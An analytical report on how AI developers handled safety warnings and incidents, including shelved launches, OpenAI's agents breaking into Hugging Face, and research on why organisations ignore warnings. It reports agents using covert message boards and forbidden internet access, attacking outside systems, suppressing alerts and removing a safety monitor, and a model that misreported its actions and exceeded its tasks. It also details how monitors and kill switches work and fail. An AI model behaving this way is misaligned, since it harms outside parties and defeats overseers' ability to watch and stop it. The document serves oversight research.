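Former xAI employees have described warnings inside the company about sexual content from its chatbot, Grok. Their accounts are personal recollections, which deserve less weight than Meta's internal messages. Grok's users later flooded X, the social network, with images in which the chatbot had undressed real people, some of them minors. Thubron writes in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that xAI faced threats of legal action and bans in some regions, and then changed the product, so the pressure that finally moved the company came from outside.

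### OpenAI's plan for an adult mode

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults who had verified their age. In January 2026 the company briefed its council on wellbeing and AI, eight outside researchers and other experts it had chosen. All eight reportedly objected, warning that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would almost certainly get access. One, thinking of people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach". Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which relays this account from the Wall Street Journal, adds that OpenAI continued the work.

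Figures on the company's age check soon supported the second objection. At one point the check was classifying about 12 per cent of minors as adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* puts the number of minors who use ChatGPT at 100 million a week. If the check failed at the same rate for all of them, it would have let through about 12 million.

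Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president for product policy, also opposed the adult mode and raised concerns about the company's safeguards against child exploitation. OpenAI fired her in early January, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. The company says it fired her over an allegation of sex discrimination, which she denies, and that her opposition to the product played no part. Outsiders can't tell which version is true. Colleagues considering objections of their own may not have been able to either, and the dismissal may have discouraged them whatever the reason for it.

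OpenAI postponed ChatGPT's adult mode in March 2026 and gave a commercial reason. In Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, a spokesperson said the company wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, and that "getting the experience right" would take longer. Later that month, OpenAI confirmed to the Financial Times that it had shelved the plan indefinitely. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* attributes the decision to concerns among employees and investors, and mentions trouble training models that had previously avoided erotic conversation. OpenAI said it wanted to wait for long-term research. The feature still had no launch date in early September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

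The advisers got the outcome they wanted, but probably not because they had any power to force it. The company kept working on the product after they unanimously objected. It stopped about two months later, when investors were worried and management wanted to concentrate on business products. Thubron notes that OpenAI also cited a change of focus when it closed its video app Sora, which had not caused a comparable dispute. The advisers' warning may have been the deciding factor, or it may have given the company a respectable reason to drop a product that no longer fit its plans.

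### Astra and the Critical threshold

On the evening of 6 August 2026, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyber capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's framework describes a Critical model as one that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

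OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. Teams whose work met the requirements could carry on. The company acted because Astra might be dangerous, without waiting for anyone to show that it was. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue.

Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that meeting the new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to the company's research. The expanded monitoring of training and testing alone used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Safety and alignment research got priority for the new environments, so the staff most likely to find further problems lost the least time.

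On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored perfectly on a public test of its ability to exploit known flaws. The company worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from recent flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also watched it find unknown weaknesses in a hardened browser and turn them into a working attack.

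OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards were now good enough for release. It restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. The company admitted that the restrictions would also block some legitimate work on repairing weak systems (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Blocking that work harms safety as well as business, because attackers can act while defenders are still waiting for access.

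Everything known about this episode comes from OpenAI. Its posts don't say who ordered the pause, who judged the safeguards sufficient, or whether anyone argued against either decision. They do show the company accepting a real setback because of a threshold it had written down beforehand.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and its coding assistant, Codex. During testing, researchers flagged that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always report its actions accurately, and went beyond its assigned tasks without asking. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations.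 The original Wall Street Journal report did not identify the evaluations.

The company announced on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, that it would not release the model. Jain explained the decision on the record. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the new version had improved in some ways and was less likely to give up on hard tasks, but that these gains did not make up for the faults. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done. Jain did not say what score would have met that bar, or who made the final decision.

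After the sycophantic update of 2025, OpenAI promised to treat faults including deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. None of the reports says that the company applied that promise here. The resemblance is still notable, because in early 2025 a poor result on a deception test would mostly have gone into a record of overall progress.

OpenAI gave up less by scrapping the new model's release than the headlines suggested. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that the company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before it scrapped the release, and had other models on the way. Customers could keep using the earlier Astra, which was safer than the new model on the measures that mattered. Launching the new model would also have been awkward because Altman had publicly endorsed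 slower development that month.

### Meta's delay of Muse

Meta's Muse is an assistant that can send emails, book travel and sell a car on its user's behalf, which requires access to a lot of private information. Vishal Shah, a vice president for AI products, told Reuters that Meta had postponed an April 2026 release to make Muse more secure, and that the extra work had brought it up to "the minimum bar". Neither he nor Zuckerberg said whose warning had prompted the delay. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September.

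Employees were still reporting faults that week. Paul, who covered the launch for Reuters and saw some of their internal posts, describes one reporting that the assistant had got past its restrictions and exposed a person's private photographs. Other staff were delighted with the assistant, and one had used it to arrange much of a honeymoon. Meta did not respond to questions about the incidents. Shah said nobody could promise there would never be a mistake, but that Meta had designed every part of the system to be as safe and private as possible.

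A week later, Zuckerberg cited the delay in an argument about whether the whole industry should slow down. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), he wrote that Meta had held Muse back for several months for safety and security and had not called on anyone else to do the same. He argued that companies have good reasons of their own to be careful, because people won't use assistants that disobey them and a harmful product exposes its maker to lawsuits.

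On the available evidence, Meta accepted a delay of about five months, then launched despite reports of serious flaws. These decisions can be consistent if the remaining flaws were rare or easy to fix. Meta hasn't said what its minimum standard for launch was, so outsiders can't check whether the photograph incident fell below it.

### Comparing the cases

The table covers the six cases with the fullest accounts.

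| Case | Source of the account | Basis of the warning | Threshold set in advance | Who decided | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, launched | OpenAI's admission | Testers' impressions | None for sycophancy | Unnamed, at OpenAI | Low |
| Meta's companions, launched | Court filing, disputed by Meta | Staff judgement | None known | Zuckerberg, on the state's account | Unknown |
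| Adult mode, pursued and then shelved | Mostly press reports, with OpenAI confirming the outcome | Experts' judgement, then an error rate | None known | OpenAI's management | Low by March 2026 |
| Astra, partly paused and then restricted | OpenAI's statements | Tests and expert assessment | Yes, and published | Unnamed, at OpenAI | High |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved | OpenAI's statements and press reports | Two evaluations and researchers' findings | A "bar", not published | Unnamed, at OpenAI | Moderate |
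| Muse, delayed and then launched | Meta's statements and leaked posts | Security concerns, then staff tests | A "minimum bar", not published | Meta's management | About five months |

The cost of delay explains these outcomes less well than one might expect. OpenAI could have held the sycophantic GPT-4o update for a week at almost no expense but didn't, yet it accepted an expensive pause on Astra. Cost probably matters more when the evidence is weak, because it gives a doubtful executive a reason to go ahead, as even a small cost apparently did with GPT-4o.

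The form of the evidence seems to matter more. In April 2025, the evidence for launching consisted of scores and the evidence against it consisted of impressions, and the decision followed the scores. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the safety side had its own scores. Measurements also help a safety team by giving the executive something to cite when investors or customers ask why a product is late. But numbers were not enough to settle the decision on the adult mode, where the age check's error rate was one of several concerns.

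A threshold set in advance leaves staff with less to argue about. Once OpenAI had written down what Critical meant, its staff could ask whether Astra might meet that description without first persuading anyone that it was worth stopping for. Meta's safety staff had to win both arguments at once, and on whether the problem was worth stopping for, they faced a chief executive with a settled view about censorship. Unpublished thresholds are weaker because a company can change them without outsiders noticing, although staff may.

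As far as public accounts show, no safety team in these cases stopped a launch against management's wishes. Leaders at OpenAI and Meta heeded the warnings and chose to hold back, but no public record shows that they were required to. The people who explained the decisions spoke on behalf of the companies.

Meta's two cases are close to a controlled comparison because Zuckerberg led the company during both. In 2024 he reportedly wanted fewer restrictions than his safety staff did, and in 2026 he defended a delay of several months. But the kind of danger had changed. A companion that flirts with a teenager may be doing what keeps the teenager coming back, whereas an assistant that leaks its owner's photographs has failed at its job, so the product team has its own reasons to fix it. OpenAI's cases fit this distinction fairly well. Users liked the sycophantic model in tests, but few people want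 a coding assistant that misreports its own work. Safety staff may therefore need binding power most when the dangerous behavior is part of what attracts users.

OpenAI's two restrained decisions came after July 2026, when its models broke into Hugging Face, and while governments and competitors were watching closely. Companies may have become more cautious because they had better thresholds and tests, or because a public failure would have hurt them more that autumn than in any earlier year. Six cases are too few to separate these explanations. If the second is the main one, companies could become less cautious once the scrutiny fades.

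### Warnings that never become public

Most warnings that work never become public. A tester finds a fault, the product team fixes it, and the product launches a few days late. Zuckerberg described the Muse delay as part of Meta's "day-to-day work", and he mentioned it only when it helped him in a dispute about slowing down. Ignored warnings can become public in more ways, through a lawsuit, a resignation, a leak or visible harm to users.

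Uneven news coverage can make companies seem to ignore safety warnings far more often than they do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety staff issue 100 warnings and product teams heed 90 of them. If newspapers report three of the heeded warnings and six of the ignored ones, a reader would conclude that companies ignore two warnings in three, when they actually ignore one in ten. Coverage can also understate how often companies ignore warnings, because a warning ignored without visible consequences is as likely to stay hidden as one that was heeded.

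Selection also weakens the comparison between the two groups. A company has more reason to announce that it stopped a launch because a model crossed a published threshold than because a tester felt uneasy, and in the first case it may have to explain the delay anyway. Companies may therefore often heed warnings based on judgement without the public learning of it, which would make measurements and thresholds look more decisive than they are. Only the developers' own records could show how many such warnings there were, and none of the companies in these cases has published a count.

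## How does an alert about a running model reach someone who can stop it?

Someone has to decide what to do about a launch warning before the launch date, but an alert about a model that is already running has no such deadline, and the model keeps running while staff work out what the alert means. At OpenAI, employees saw signs of trouble in late May 2026, more than six weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The people who led its incident response in early July did not know what those employees had seen.

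### From the first sign to the stop

Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, an agent in a training run starts contacting an outside website, although its task is supposed to run without internet access. A network tool may detect the unusual connection, as may a second AI model that reads the agent's actions and its chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts). Both can detect problems only in work that engineers have connected them to.

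A person or program then has to judge how serious the sign is. OpenAI built a system to do this for its internal coding agents, with its GPT-5.4 model as the monitor. According to AiNews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*, the system gave each interaction a severity level within 30 minutes of its completion and alerted the safety oversight and security response teams to anything suspicious. That is quick for a five-minute coding question, but if the system treated an agent's whole session as one interaction, an agent that worked for days could do a lot of damage before the 30 minutes began.

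A serious alert should page a particular person on duty by ringing their phone, because an email to a team inbox may go unread until Monday. That person acknowledges the page to confirm that they have taken charge. If they don't, the system should ring the next person on the list.

Deciding whether to intervene is often the hardest step. She may not know what the training run is for, and stopping it could waste days of her colleagues' work. She needs permission to stop it without asking its owner, who is asleep, and a rule for what to do when she can't tell whether the alert is real. Stopping the model can also be difficult because it may be running in several places. Afterwards, the team that runs the model should explain what happened and fix the problem, and someone outside that team should check the fix before the run restarts.

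The agent keeps working while the alert is being handled, so a fast step can't make up for a slow one. A monitor that raises an alert in one minute achieves little if people then take three hours to decide whether to stop the agent.

### The sighting in late May

In the spring and summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing found unintended ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face of 11 to 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The main source on what OpenAI's staff knew is the company's own technical report.

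Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board, as well as some instances of internet access that the company had forbidden. OpenAI doesn't name the team or say whether the team told anyone. OpenAI says the leaders handling an incident in early July didn't know about the message board, so any alert the team raised had not reached them.

The team might have let the matter rest for two reasons. Agents often look for shortcuts to a high score, which researchers call reward hacking, and most of these shortcuts are as simple as finding an answer on a public website. Someone who sees them every week could treat the new case as more of the same. The models in training were also experiments that OpenAI did not intend to release, so there was no upcoming launch that would have led someone to ask about them.

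A mandatory reporting rule would have relied less on that team's judgment of what was important. The company had already decided that many of these agents should not have internet access, so a rule could have required anyone who saw one of those agents using it to send a written alert to the central safety function the same day. The central staff would have had to make someone responsible for the alert and reply by a deadline. If they didn't reply in time, the training run would have paused.

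Missing the alert delayed OpenAI's response and probably also affected the model that later drove the break-in. That model was in training while the message board and the internet access were available. In a later review, OpenAI found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply over one of the training runs that contributed to that model. The company thinks training reinforced this behaviour and probably made agents more inclined to repeat it in tests. Pausing the run in May might therefore have produced a somewhat different model in July.

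### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. OpenAI's account seems to say they also saw the agents using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. The test was meant to make agents attack things, so odd traffic from it may have looked like the test working. This alert seems to merit more attention than the sighting in May, because better monitoring wouldn't have helped. The tool raised the alarm two weeks before the breach, and the right people received it and found where the traffic came from, but the failure came when they decided what to do about it.

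A hand-over rule would have made it harder to let the test continue, because the staff on call would have had to write down their reasons and send them to someone with authority over the test and to OpenAI's alignment researchers, who study whether models do what their developers intend. An alignment researcher would have been more likely to find it strange that agents were leaving notes for one another, even in a hacking test. She might also have asked whether anyone had seen this before, and found the team that had.

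The decision to continue should also have had an expiry date. If it had lapsed after three days, somebody would have had to renew it on 30 June, with more evidence and more than a week left before the attack.

### The outage in early July

Late on 4 July, the internal service that supplied the agents with software became unavailable under heavy use. When responders investigated the next day, they found that an unauthorised user had administrator rights, and they opened a security incident. They took the service offline, preserved its storage, withdrew the passwords that agents had been using, and had a rebuilt version online within about six hours of opening the incident. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

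The response repaired the broken service quickly and fairly thoroughly. But according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response did not know that the message board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant. One team had seen the board in late May, and the on-call staff had apparently identified it eight days before the incident opened. If so, the incident-response staff already had the information but did not pass it from one shift to the next. OpenAI may have described the June alert with hindsight, and the on-call staff may have understood less than its account suggests. Even then, the leaders should have had the June file, because it concerned the same service and the same test.

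The restart was probably the best opportunity to prevent the breach. The tests were already off, so a few more days' delay would have caused little disruption, and nobody would have had to take responsibility for interrupting them. A compulsory hand-over would have kept the tests off until someone who didn't run them had read every earlier alert about the service and confirmed that the repair fixed the cause. The responders had closed the route they had found, but by 8 July, the day after the restart, agents had internet access again.

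### After the breach

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known what was happening between 8 and 13 July, so there was no alert to pass on. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it was using chain-of-thought monitors on many of its training runs and on most internal use of its coding agents, but not on these tests.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether the attackers had reached its data. Hugging Face's investigation found the address of an OpenAI server, but the two companies didn't connect the attack to OpenAI until 20 July. An OpenAI employee who knew about all the events of May, June and early July might have asked on 17 July whether the attack came from OpenAI.

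OpenAI's next internal alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, the agents kept gaining access to OpenAI's own research systems. On 20 July the company linked its findings to Hugging Face and informed Hugging Face, and it told the public on 21 July.

Stopping everything took longer still. By 23 July OpenAI had reports that all work involving that family of models had shut down, but on 29 July it found another version still running and shut it down. Stopping a model requires a reliable list of where it is running, and OpenAI evidently didn't have one. It was more careful about restarting this time. Even its lower-risk cybersecurity tests did not restart automatically, and each kind of work had to meet conditions on network access, monitoring and review before it could resume.

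### How much outsiders have checked

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. Their work did not cover OpenAI's investigation process, its planned remedies or the earlier incidents in training, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out. The account of what employees knew and whom they told therefore comes only from OpenAI.

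OpenAI published some embarrassing details, above all the advice of 27 June, which makes its account more believable. But two documents it released on the same day differ on how far it was to blame. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which leaves open whether anyone made a mistake, but wrote in the blog post that they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which reported on these documents, took the harsher view that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

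METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, which would help to explain the agents' behaviour. Investigators would also have to interview the staff on call and read their messages to find out why a sighting in May didn't reach the people in charge in July.

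### New rules for paging and stopping

OpenAI announced a more centralised incident response on 26 August. It had found that the agents' behaviour didn't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so no single team was clearly responsible for it. In November it added Control Room, a central system for cutting off models.

| | During the incident | Under the rules announced since |
|---|---|---|
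| Which work has chain-of-thought monitors | Many training runs and most internal coding, but not the hacking tests | All training and tests in which a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, or more so, uses tools |
| Who hears about a severe alert | The staff on call, in June | Security staff and researchers, by a page at any hour |
| If staff can't tell whether the alert is real | No published rule | They are expected to pause the work after 30 minutes |
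| If nobody answers the page | No published rule | Automatic shutdown of tests, which OpenAI was still building in August |
| Time needed to stop | Five and a half hours from the alert to the first stops on 19 July | At most 35 seconds from the instruction to stop |
| Who approves a restart | Not stated | A designated person or team, whom OpenAI has not named |

In June, the responders apparently needed a reason to stop the test. Under the new 30-minute rule, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" that the alert is a false positive. This makes the alert nearly binding, although OpenAI hasn't said whether a senior researcher could overrule the pause.

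The rule might still not have stopped the test in June. It applies only to the most severe alerts, and responders who had traced the scanning to a hacking test could have thought that explained it. Much depends on what OpenAI counts as severe. The company is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. That list would have required the responders to escalate the message board, whatever they thought of the scanning.

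OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach if they had been running in July. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this. When OpenAI reviewed old transcripts, it also tuned the monitors to catch the kinds of behaviour it now knew had occurred, so they may do worse on the next incident. A page is also useful only if the person who answers it acts, and the June alert came far earlier than this page would have.

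A real case followed in September, when a model in training gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's staff received an alert within 15 minutes but took two and a half hours to cut off the run, according to Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA*. These figures also come from the company. If the 30-minute rule applied, staff should have paused the run about 45 minutes after the trouble began. Detection took only about a tenth of the time. Staff may have hesitated after the alert, or decided quickly and then struggled to shut the run down.

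Agents can also stop the monitors that watch them from working. During coding tasks in October, one OpenAI agent suppressed security alerts and another removed a safety monitor (The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*).

### Pausing training

The people on duty decide whether to stop a single run, but after the July breach OpenAI held back whole categories of work. On 20 July it shut down the service that provided isolated environments for training agents, and later restored it with restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and announced this on 18 August. The largest planned runs were still on hold then, while smaller training runs and tests continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said the pause "did not halt all research".

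Restricting one model may do little to slow a company as a whole. In the week after OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power it gave to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2 per cent, while the amount it gave to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, making up for about 85 per cent of the fall (The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). These figures imply that models of Astra's class had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

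An executive who agrees to stop one model can move its expensive machines to other models instead of leaving them idle. This should make safety staff's requests easier to grant, though the team whose work stops still loses time. Moving the machines makes sense when the danger comes from a particular model, but pausing one model wouldn't help if the weakness were in a service that all the models shared. That was the case in July, and OpenAI was right to shut the service down for everyone.

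The September incident led to another pause, this time in the training of OpenAI's most powerful models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. As far as OpenAI's account shows, a similar discovery of forbidden internet access four months earlier, in late May, hadn't stopped any runs. The new rules and the memory of the Hugging Face incident may each explain some of this difference.

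Anthropic also held back work that summer. It said on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

### Control Room

Until November, stopping a run at OpenAI could depend on the code researchers had written for it. Researchers constantly change these programs, so a stop command built into each one might fail when it was needed. On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, which is meant to avoid this problem.

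*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how a running job can be stopped through Control Room. When a researcher starts a job, the program requests an identification number from Control Room. It must include this number in every request to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. Before answering each request, the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop the job, staff or a monitoring system sends its number to Control Room, and the engines then refuse all further requests from that job.

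The researcher's program may keep running after that, but it gets nothing more from the model. This doesn't require the research team's cooperation, and it works even if no one on the team is available. The refusal also covers every model and engine the job was using, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. This addresses part of the problem OpenAI had in July, when one version of a model kept running after the others had stopped.

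A job can continue for up to 35 seconds after Control Room receives an instruction to withdraw its permission. The engines handle too many requests to check each one afresh, so they store recent permissions for a short time. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero, but that would have made little difference on 27 June because nobody gave Control Room an instruction.

OpenAI lets the model that monitors training stop some jobs without waiting for a person, depending on how serious the case is, Clubic reports. The person on duty then decides whether to restart the job, which is easier to do carefully in the middle of the night than deciding whether to stop it. However, the model will sometimes stop harmless jobs, and researchers will tolerate only so many false alarms.

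Control Room also requires an approved safety case before the start of any research job in which a model acts as an agent. Raj doesn't say who approves it. If the approver is outside the research team, the team has to persuade a sceptic, but the safety case may become a formality if the team's own manager can approve it.

If Control Room breaks down or someone sabotages it, the engines reject every request until it works again. When OpenAI announced this, it applied to research on the company's most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days. Control Room also searches continuously for engines that somebody has started without connecting them to it. The arrangement doesn't cover ChatGPT or the models that OpenAI's customers use, which the company has separate ways of shutting down.

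No independent body has published a check of any of this. CIOL points out that OpenAI hasn't released figures on how often staff have used Control Room to stop a job, or how many of those stops were mistakes. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether people on duty feel free to use it.

### Telling the people affected

Some alerts must also reach people outside the company, because the harm falls on them. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. It was less forthcoming about another episode, in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on 4 September about roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly, and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour within weeks, according to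 SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

The engineer who stops a run at night is a poor choice to notify the people whose systems the agents reached. She may not know who they are, and the company's lawyers will probably want to see any message before it goes out. In its August plan, OpenAI promised to settle who may stop a run, who may restart it, and who decides on telling affected parties "where appropriate". It set time limits for notifying its own staff and for pausing the work, but none for telling the people whose systems its agents had entered.

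## Why do organisations fail to act on warnings?

A warning can fail because the person who sees a danger says too little, or because the person who hears about it carries on anyway. A rule that prevents one failure may not prevent the other. A duty to report might have helped in late May 2026, when an OpenAI team saw agents using forbidden internet access and the news didn't reach the people who later needed it. It would have changed nothing at Meta, where, according to New Mexico, the chief executive knew what his safety staff wanted and disagreed.

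Most of the research on why organisations fail to act on warnings comes from outside AI. Psychologists have observed how people deliver bad news, information systems researchers have studied failing software projects, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying a single space shuttle launch.

### Bad news that people keep to themselves

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser recruited people for what was supposedly a comparison of deodorants. The participants overheard that a man called Glenn Lester should phone home immediately because there was very good news for him or, in the other version, very bad news. Then Lester walked in. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, nine participants gave him the full message straight away when the news was good, but only two did when it was bad. People with bad news were more likely to tell him to call home without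 saying what kind of news it was. The article doesn't give the group sizes, so these counts show the direction of the effect better than its strength.

Rosen and Tesser called people's reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect. The form most relevant to safety alerts is a message that gives only part of the bad news. An engineer might find that a model's faulty answers about painkillers could lead to a child being poisoned, but write only "you may want to look at the medical answers again". The engineer has technically reported the fault, but the product lead can't tell from the message that a child could be poisoned.

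Psychologists disagree about why people are reluctant to give bad news. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson asked participants to give people their test results, and found that participants delivered bad results more slowly only if they thought the other person could see them. That suggests they were displaying reluctance to avoid seeming callous. Dibble (2017) reached a different conclusion in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*. He asked students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's score on an exam that decided whether the friend would graduate on time, and that the friend then asked about it. Among the 309 students in the main analysis, average reluctance to tell was 5.44 out of 7 when the friend had failed and 2.27 when the friend had passed. It made no difference whether the friend asked in person, by text or by email. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance far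 better than fear of being blamed.

An imagined conversation may not resemble a real one, and friends differ from colleagues. In *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013), 165 pairs of women gave each other real news. The mum effect, a reluctance to pass on bad news, appeared between both friends and strangers. A desire to look good explained the results better than concern for the other person did.

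The best rule depends on why people stay quiet. If they are afraid of looking callous, a duty to report gives them an excuse, since everyone knows they had no choice. If they dread hurting a colleague, the duty won't remove that dread, but they may find it easier to send the alert to the central safety function than to the colleague whose launch it threatens. Dibble's results give some reason to doubt that a sense of duty is enough. The obligation his students felt to pass on the score accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in their reluctance, while whether the news was good or bad accounted for 53 per cent. But he measured a feeling of obligation to a friend, which is weaker than a rule that an employer enforces.

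Similar behaviour appears in companies, where reports pass through several people. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* summarises a series of studies of software projects, many of them by Mark Keil and his colleagues. In one, which reviewed the records of 56 experienced project managers, 60 per cent of their reports were biased, and optimistic bias was more than twice as common as pessimistic bias. At least 40 per cent of the reports therefore made a project look better than it was. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a warning passes through three managers, each with an independent 40 per cent chance of softening it. Its chance of reaching the top unsoftened is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. The simplest remedy is to let the person who found the fault write directly to the person who can stop the launch.

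Employees were also less likely to report a problem if they thought they were responsible for it, or if they believed there was still time to fix it. Both conditions often apply to a product engineer who finds a fault in her own model three weeks before launch. They apply much less to a tester on the central team, who didn't build the model and whose job is to find faults. If the mum effect holds here, product teams will raise alerts later and in milder terms than central staff would about the same fault. A reporting deadline can counter the delay if it runs from when the engineer first sees the problem, because a deadline that runs from when she is sure of the cause would let her spend the three weeks investigating without reporting anything.

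### What employees learn from one another

Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational Silence*, argue that silence can become a property of a whole organisation. Managers who fear criticism, or who believe that they know best and that disagreement is unhealthy, tend to centralise decisions and give employees few ways to report bad news upwards. Employees talk to one another about what happens to people who complain, and come to share a belief that speaking up is pointless or dangerous.

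Their paper proposes a theory and reports no data. Three years later the same two researchers and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and 85 per cent recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. That figure doesn't measure how often people stay silent, because someone who held back once in a twenty-year career counts the same as someone who does it every week.

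In one of the software studies, a project worker said he had escalated his concerns as far as he could. His managers then took him to lunch, thanked him, and told him they no longer needed him, which his colleagues presumably noticed. Project managers in another of the studies said they would be less willing to report honestly on a project that a senior executive had repeatedly championed, and one interviewee described criticising such a project as "career suicide".

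This theory predicts that the projects senior people care about most will produce the fewest alerts, so a team that sends none may be safe or may be afraid to speak up. OpenAI's adult mode was such a project, since Sam Altman had announced it himself. Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who opposed it, lost her job, although the company denies any connection. Comparing how many alerts colleagues sent about the feature before and after she left could help show whether there was an effect, but OpenAI has published no such count. The company's account of the late-May sighting also leaves open whether fear of interrupting an important training run played any part.

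Requiring a reply to each alert counters the belief that speaking up is pointless. It helps more if the whole company can see the outcome of each alert, because people who have never sent one also need to know that alerts get answers. Fear of speaking up is harder to remove. MIT Sloan Management Review recommends that project managers also report to an office outside the sponsoring executive's control. In a survey of members of the Project Management Institute, a professional body, trust in their supervisor did more than any other factor to make people willing to expose a failing project.

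More inspection can lead staff to hide more information. In a study of state government managers who reported to an oversight board, several projects fell into a cycle in which staff hid information from auditors, the auditors concluded that the staff were incompetent or dishonest and looked harder, and the staff hid more. Aghion and Tirole's theory similarly predicts that people will keep information from a superior who may overrule them. If a central safety function gains stop authority, it should have its own access to models and test results so that it doesn't have to rely on what the product team chooses to tell it.

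### Bad news that managers hear and ignore

HealthCare.gov, the American government's health insurance website, failed at its launch in October 2013. In late March, an outside consulting firm had warned of problems, and senior White House officials reportedly heard about its findings in April. Some members of Congress say they were still being told in September that the project was on track.

Researchers call this the deaf effect. Keil and Daniel Robey introduced the term after interviewing auditors of computer projects, some of whom had reported serious trouble and seen managers carry on with the project anyway. Interviews can't separate the effect of the message from that of the messenger, so later researchers ran experiments in which everyone receives the same warning about the same project and only the description of the sender changes.

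*The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, 2006) describes an experiment with 60 students. Participants found the message more relevant when the person reporting the problem seemed credible, and those who found it relevant were more willing to change course. The reporter's gender also affected how relevant the message seemed.

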